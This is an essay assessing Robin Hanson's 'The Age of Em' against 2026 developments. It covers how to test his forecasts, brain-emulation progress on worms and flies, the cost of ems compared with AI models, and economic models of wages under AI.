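A novelist writing about the first em would need a person willing to die during the scan, a company that owned the scan, and a law that allowed or forbade copies. Hanson can describe the typical em without any of these. Yet these early choices might decide what kind of society follows. He told Poole that if only a few people were willing to be scanned, they would each earn trillions. People that rich could campaign for limits on copying, or refuse any contract that let an employer end a copy. Hanson's baseline has light regulation and mostly short-lived copies, so it starts after these people have either failed to change the rules or chosen not to try.

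Hanson leaves such efforts out on purpose. In another passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson says he looks first for what is likely to happen "if no special effort is made to avoid it". He adds that people usually find it acceptable to discuss failing to solve a social problem only to scare others into solving it. A future without such efforts is a sensible place to start, but whether people will make them is also something to predict, and people about to lose their ability to earn wages would have strong reasons to try. Because Hanson leaves out the people who might act, readers lack most of what they would need to judge whether those people would.

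A description of how ems normally live also leaves out timing, so it doesn't show how urgent a policy decision can be. Baum quotes Hanson's statement that humans who own no part of the em economy are "likely to starve". A government could prevent this by giving every citizen a small investment before growth takes off. If investments kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, 100 dollars would become about 410,000 in a year. The same 100 dollars received six months late would become only about 6,400 by that date.

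Unlikely events are the other gap. McCluskey complains that Hanson's analysis treats a disaster with superintelligent software as improbable without saying what to do about a modest chance of a huge loss. This follows partly from his habit of picking the likeliest option wherever one stands out. Suppose he does so at ten points, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of something going badly wrong. The baseline contains no disasters, but the chance of at least one is

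1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people who judge probability through scenarios favour a plan that succeeds by a series of likely steps, and neglect the many unlikely ways it could fail. Anyone planning for the em era would therefore need a list of the alternative scenarios Hanson rejected, with the probability and consequences of each.

### How to check the 30 and 10 per cent

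To check whether the book usefully informs 30 per cent of future situations, or 10 per cent if its key assumptions may fail, someone would first have to decide what counts as a situation and what the book has to improve on. A situation could be a decision that a person faces in the em era, such as where to build a data centre or whether to sign a contract that covers future copies. The book would usefully inform that decision if its readers predicted the result better than equally able people who hadn't read it.

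Gardner and Tetlock describe a similar comparison in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011). They imagine scoring famous pundits against rival pundits, the pundits' own readers, and crude extrapolation or random guessing. Extrapolation is a good baseline for Hanson because he often assumes that things will go on as before. His book should get no credit for a forecast that anyone could have made without it.

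The result would also depend on the scoring rule. Suppose that in a trial with 200 situations, Hanson's readers predict better than the other group in 70, worse in 50 and equally well in 80. Counting only the 70 would mean the book helped in 35 per cent of situations, more than the 30 per cent he promised. But even readers of a worthless book would do better in some situations and worse in others by luck. Subtracting the 50 from the 70 to allow for this leaves a net benefit in only 10 per cent of situations.

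Hanson's 10 per cent is also ambiguous. He might mean that the book will be some help with a tenth of the situations in whatever future arrives, or that there is a one in ten chance of a future in which it helps with nearly everything, and that it is useless otherwise. The average is the same, as it was with the hundred claims, but every planner should read the book for its occasional useful pages if he means the first, while most can ignore it until they see signs that ems are coming if he means the second.

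If he means the second, a single future can't show that he was wrong, because he expected complete failure nine times out of ten. One would need many forecasts with similar odds. Even then, 20 independent forecasts with a 10 per cent chance each would all fail about 12 per cent of the time, so 20 failures would be only mild evidence that the odds were too high. If the stated chance were 30 per cent, all 20 would fail less than once in a thousand times, so the same result would be strong evidence.

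Bets on separate claims would be more informative. Cato Unbound's *The Tests Are Underway* (2011) summarises Hanson's view that wagers, unlike predictions alone, have consequences for the people who make them. He could offer bets that return everyone's money unless ems come to do most paid work. He might bet that typical em pay in the sixth month after that point will be less than four times the cost of renting the hardware, or that more than half of all ems will live in the ten largest cities. Hanson would have to specify the date, the range and who does the measuring before anyone could accept, and he rarely does so in the book.

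## What holds if AI comes before brain emulation

Bets on em pay would probably return everyone's money, because AI models that learn from data have reached the labour market well ahead of any scanned brain. Hanson expected the opposite order, largely because of some informal conversations. According to Slate Star Codex, he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years, and they said about 5 to 10 per cent. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take

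20 / 0.10 = 200 years or 20 / 0.05 = 400 years

Hanson thought emulation needed only about a century, so he concluded that it would come first.

Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years. Hanson relied on a few hopeful futurists for the date of emulation and, as far as Alexander could tell, asked no neuroscientists. Hanson's question about past progress has some merit, since researchers have seen the last 20 years of their field and can only guess at the next 50. But he needed to ask people who scan and model brains the same question before he could compare the two dates.

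Alexander also doubted that the pace would stay constant as funding grew. Hanson argues in the book that extra money usually buys much less than proportionate progress, and he cites a 2011 paper by Alston and colleagues. Alexander found that the paper compares crop productivity with government spending on farm research, and he thinks private research money usually has a much larger effect. Even if Hanson's rule holds for AI, it isn't enough to support his forecast. Suppose progress rises only with the cube root of funding (an invented figure). A thousandfold increase in funding would still make progress ten times faster, so the 180 years left on the shorter estimate would become 18.

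Alexander's other argument was that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. They built cars without imitating muscle, and the Wright brothers' plane didn't flap its wings. AI mostly wasn't built by copying biology either, though nobody wrote it by hand. In Hanson's comparison with old software, training automates the job of watching a program and writing a new one that does the same thing. A computer adjusts billions of numbers until a model's output resembles what people write, and nobody has to work out how they do it. So engineers didn't need the discovery about how minds work that McCluskey thought might upset Hanson's premises.

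### Where the two technologies stand

By late 2026, trained models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they are still uneven substitutes for staff. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) lists writing code, analysing data, generating text and helping with decisions among the work that AI increasingly does. Jackson and Kanik, both economists, expect AI to help people such as nurses and managers without easily replacing them.

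Brain emulation is much further from doing paid work. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

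The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, yet Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes more than 25 years of largely unsuccessful attempts to simulate it. One reason is that the worm's movement makes its neurons harder to record. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the best recordings capture about half its neurons when researchers immobilise it and less than a third when it moves freely. The most advanced model of the whole worm can crawl but can't learn.

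Researchers have done better with the fruit fly. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. Google made the map with the Janelia research campus and other partners, and it contains about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, 2026). Six months earlier, the company Eon Systems had shown a software copy of 139,255 fly neurons making a simulated body walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the simulated fly can't form a memory.

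Within days of the September release, people on social media had virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, answered that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of either cell. A well-known fly model from 2024 gave every neuron the same properties and multiplied all the connections by one constant, which its makers found by trial and error. It still reproduced the fly's response to sugar reasonably well, though with most of the virtual brain silenced. Mineault adds that wiring determines more of what the brain does in flies than in the mammalian cortex, where learning matters more. So success with flies may not carry over to people.

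Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain has been emulated. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. This is awkward for Hanson, who defines a good em by its behaviour. A company could scan a plumber's brain, train a network to correct the scan's errors, and sell a product that behaves like the plumber for an afternoon but is really a trained model with a brain map attached.

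Researchers have modelled only regions of the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. The Allen Institute's May 2026 article *How far are we from a human brain simulation* mentions a model of 230,000 neurons from the visual cortex, about a third of 1 per cent of the total. It puts full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish three to eight years away, and a human emulation probably a few decades away.

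Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a map of the mouse brain would cost at least 7 billion dollars and take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks 100 million dollars and five years would be enough, because researchers can swell brain tissue to make it easier to see, label neurons in different colours and use AI to trace them. But a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so mapping one at the same price per cubic millimetre would cost 240 billion dollars.

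*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the main barrier as experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. The capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. Researchers can now watch a million cells about 20 times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that a whole human brain would require 17.2 trillion. Closing that 860,000-fold gap would take about 85 years at the same rate of growth. An emulation might not need all those readings if scientists could work out what a neuron does from its shape and chemistry, but nobody can do that reliably yet. Hanson's guess of roughly a century for emulation therefore still looks reasonable, although he made a large error about AI.

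Memory is another major gap, because most brain models keep the strength of every connection fixed and so can't learn. The LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but no longer, too short even for a spur's one-hour task. To add learning, researchers would need to know how each type of connection changes over hours and days. But the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't look at the same connection twice.

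### Hanson's later forecasts

Since the 2018 paperback, Hanson has become vaguer about when the next great change will come and how fast the economy will grow afterward. In the book, emulation takes about a century to arrive, and the economy then doubles every month. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expects the world economy to enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries". The transition would last about a decade, after which the economy might double "every few months or faster".

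Hanson compared ems with language models on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The conversation also covered full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years, a pause in innovation lasting several centuries, and why chess and routine benchmarks poorly predict AI's economic effects. Hanson hasn't dropped the em scenario, and he gave a talk under the book's title in Puerto Rico in 2026.

A transition centuries away seems hard to reconcile with software that can already do a skilled programmer's work for a day. Hanson could reply that his growth forecast requires machines to replace most workers, which is very different from doing some of their tasks.

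### If ems arrive second

Ems could still matter if they arrived late and competed well with AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives the only detailed comparison of costs, using rough estimates made with help from an AI model. One em running at human speed would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of all its connections in memory. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour to run. The same chips could run the em at up to five times human speed, so an hour of its work could cost as little as $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional.

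That gap alone wouldn't rule out an em economy. If the price of computing halved every two years, as in Hanson's 2001 example, an em would cost no more than the professional after 11 to 15 years. But 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 16 to 32 dollars an hour each. An em would then resemble Beth, the lawyer in Hanson's wage argument who loses her work to copies of someone cheaper. Even if the estimate for ems is ten times too high, an hour of em work costs at least 25 times as much as an hour of a model's time. The hours aren't equally productive, but the models are improving.

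Engineers might make an em cheaper to run by training a smaller network to imitate it. The post's author thinks this could work for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but doubts it would capture how the person's beliefs change over months or years. If it didn't, the smaller network would lose most of what made the em that person. Customers would still need some reason to prefer the smaller network to an ordinary AI model.

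If AI can do most jobs before brain emulation arrives, the em era probably never starts, because ems couldn't earn enough to pay for their hardware. They might exist as patients, research subjects or companions for their families, but they wouldn't do most of the world's work.

### Conclusions that need a human mind

Some of Hanson's conclusions may still hold for any worker that an employer can copy. The table compares eight of his conclusions with trained models in late 2026.

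| Hanson's conclusion | What it depends on | How it fares with trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Firms train a worker once and copy it | Cheap copying | Holds |
| Most workers are short-lived copies | A saved state that can restart | Holds, but saves less |
| Labour costs little more than hardware | Competition, and machines that can do the job | Holds for some tasks |
| A few originals do most of the work | Employers who can copy the best | Holds, but the originals soon go out of date |
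| Workers run at very different speeds | Cost that rises in proportion to speed | Matters less |
| The economy doubles every month | Machines that can do nearly every job | No sign of it yet |
| Workers live in clans and families | Human minds | Fails |
| Humans live on their investments | Human wages that fall very low | Not so far |

Copying has worked much as Hanson expected. A company trains a model once and runs as many copies as it has chips for. Each copy can start from the same saved state, do one task and end, much like a spur. Hanson's firms use spurs mainly to avoid paying for sleep and leisure. Models need neither, so ending a copy after one task doesn't bring that saving. There is also no need to persuade a model to accept being ended.

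Like spurs, these copies don't keep what they learn. A firm can save notes for the next copy, but that copy will get much less from them than it would from practice.

There are even fewer originals than the thousand or so Hanson expected, because only a handful of companies build the leading models. But an em could compete for a subjective century, while developers replace their models within months or a few years. A model's successor may share its name and still behave quite differently, so records of earlier copies would be a less reliable guide than an em clan's records.

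Speed matters less for models because a firm that wants more work can run more copies or use a larger model. High speed also looks much harder for ems to reach than Hanson assumed. A detailed brain model has to update all its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish each update before starting the next. At 1,000 times human speed, each update would have to take a ten-millionth of a second. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, and one exchange of signals over a data-centre network takes about ten times as long, so kilo-ems would need hardware far more compact than today's. The same LessWrong post therefore puts the limit for early ems at about five times human speed. At that speed they could meet across 3,000 kilometres without a noticeable lag, so they would have little reason to crowd into a 15-kilometre city.

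### What AI labour costs

In Hanson's 2001 model, a machine worker's wage follows the price of its computer, which halves every two years in his example. AI labour is already very cheap for some tasks. By the estimates in the LessWrong post, a leading model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. A senior professional at 200 dollars an hour costs that much for less than two seconds of work.

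The cost of a job can also fall faster than the price of computers, because a better model may need less computing to do it. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and the amount a job needs halves every year. (The second figure is invented.) A job that costs 100 dollars this year could then cost about 35 dollars next year and 12.50 the year after. Anyone who competes directly with the model has to accept similar pay or find something else to do.

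For ems, low pay depends on finding people with modest demands. AI companies own their models and don't pay them, so no such search is needed for the price of AI labour to fall to the cost of running the models.

However, the price can stay well above cost if the owners don't compete. Jackson and Kanik compare a competitive AI industry with a monopoly. The monopolist charges more and sells less, so it displaces fewer workers, but total output is lower. Hanson's clans could also hold back copies to keep their price up, but he expected many clans to compete, whereas a handful of AI companies might compete less.

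### What people earn

In their main model, the economists Jackson and Kanik divide workers into three groups that AI affects differently. AI can replace the first group, such as translators and routine programmers, in producing ordinary goods. The second group, mainly engineers and researchers, helps build AI and also has useful work elsewhere. The third group, which includes doctors, teachers and managers, uses AI but neither builds it nor loses jobs to it.

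Once AI is productive enough to compete, a replaceable worker can earn no more than the price of the AI that does the same job. Engineers become more valuable because the AI industry and other firms compete for them. While people and AI still share the replaceable work, the model's equations give

engineer's wage / replaceable worker's wage = (k × A)^(1/c)

where *A* is the productivity of AI, *c* is the share of engineers in the cost of building it, and *k* is a constant. The number of workers in each group doesn't appear, so retraining some translators as engineers wouldn't narrow the gap.

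To illustrate the size of these effects with invented figures, suppose the three groups are equally large and start on equal pay, and that building AI takes engineers and replaceable workers in equal shares. By the time AI has taken over all the replaceable work in ordinary production, the former translators and programmers have moved into training and checking AI, and their pay has fallen by 45 per cent. Engineers earn 65 per cent more than before, and doctors and teachers earn 10 per cent more, in line with total output. After that, everyone's pay rises with output again, but AI has to become about six times more productive before the replaceable workers' pay returns to its original level.

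Because total output rises, taxes could leave everyone better off. In this example, the tax on engineers needed to keep replaceable workers at their old income would peak at about 27 per cent and then fall to zero. Sharing the gains equally would require a tax that rises as long as the wage gap widens.

This result is much milder than Hanson's, mainly because in the model, building AI always requires people. If AI could do the engineers' work too, engineers would also become replaceable, and Hanson's result would look more realistic. Jackson and Kanik's model fits 2026 better because people still direct most of the work of building AI, but AI companies are trying to automate that work.

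Tyler Cowen doesn't expect mass unemployment either. In *Human life in a post-AGI world*, he says that many jobs still require humans and that *comparative advantage* will keep people employed, though with more leisure in total. Comparative advantage means that workers gain by specialising in what they do least badly compared with others. Suppose a machine can produce 10 contracts or 20 translations in an hour, and a person can produce 1 contract or 4 translations. The machine is ten times as fast at contracts but only five times as fast at translation, so the person should translate while the machine drafts contracts.

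Under this argument, people are sure of a job but not of a living wage. If the machine rents for 20 dollars an hour, its translations cost 1 dollar each, so the person, who does four an hour, can earn up to 4 dollars an hour. If the rent falls to 2 dollars, the person can earn up to 40 cents. People would do much better if chips stayed scarce and expensive, or if there was plenty of work that machines couldn't do at all. Both conditions hold for now, and Cowen's prediction depends on at least one of them.

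Most people still live on wages, whereas Hanson expected humans in the em era to live on what they own. His advice to acquire assets before the change remains sensible, because the income that would have gone to ems now goes to the owners of models and chips. Trained models have less reason than human-like ems to take people's property, because they own nothing and have no retirement savings to top up. But the technology does not itself spread ownership, so anyone without assets would still be in trouble once wages fell far enough.

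### Growth and family life

The economy is nowhere near doubling every month, but this doesn't refute Hanson's forecast, because he expected such growth only once machines could do nearly every job, and present models can't. How fast companies can build the machines is a better clue. The LessWrong post uses a forecast in which the world's stock of AI chips grows from the equivalent of 18 million H100s at the end of 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. At that rate, the stock would double about every ten months, in a single industry with enormous investment behind it. This fits better with a whole economy that might one day double in a year than with one that doubles in a month.

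The forecasts about clans, marriage, religion and status are the least likely to hold if AI comes first. They depend on ems keeping human feelings that nobody can remove, while companies can retrain a model whose habits they dislike. Models learn from human writing, so they may pick up many human habits. Schons (in an interview for the Allen Institute) called them brain simulators "in a sense", because they can replicate some human behaviour. But a model can write a convincing love letter without needing a spouse or turning down a job in another city to stay near one.

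Trained models look more like the owned, docile workers Caplan described than like Hanson's ems. Caplan was wrong about how such workers would arise, since nobody had to search for obedient people to copy. But his account would have been a better guide to labour relations in 2026 than Hanson's chapters on how clans bargain with employers.

### How useful the book still is

*The Age of Em* remains a good guide to what happens when workers can be copied. A manager who has read it would expect the same worker to turn up in thousands of firms, most copies to last for a single task, and prices to fall towards the cost of hardware wherever several suppliers compete. Many people found these ideas strange in 2016. The book is a poor guide to anything that depends on what the workers want, which includes most of its chapters on society.

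Hanson deserves less credit for the economic part than this suggests, because the wage result was already in his 2001 paper, which models machines but not ems. The book mostly adds claims about how firms use copies, such as spurs and the small number of originals. It probably does inform the 10 per cent of "situations" he said it would without his key assumptions if these are business decisions about AI, but it doesn't come close if they include decisions about marriage, politics or where to live.

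The chapters on working lives would become more relevant if companies kept individual copies of a model for years so each could learn on the job. The copies would then have careers, and employers would have to decide when an experienced one had become too inflexible. Hanson's pages on contracts and debt would become more relevant if companies paid models or let them refuse work. Nearly the whole book would become relevant again if AI progress halted for a long time and people still did most work when emulation became affordable.

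The first serious evidence for brain emulation could come from a fly. Researchers could teach one fly to avoid a smell that others ignore, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation also avoids the smell. They would have to run the same software with an untrained fly's wiring, since the walking worm shows how much a trained add-on can do by itself. If the trained fly's emulation avoided the smell and the untrained fly's did not, the emulation would have kept something that one particular animal had learned. Hanson's ems would need to keep what their originals had learned before anyone could hire them, and no emulation has yet been shown to do this.
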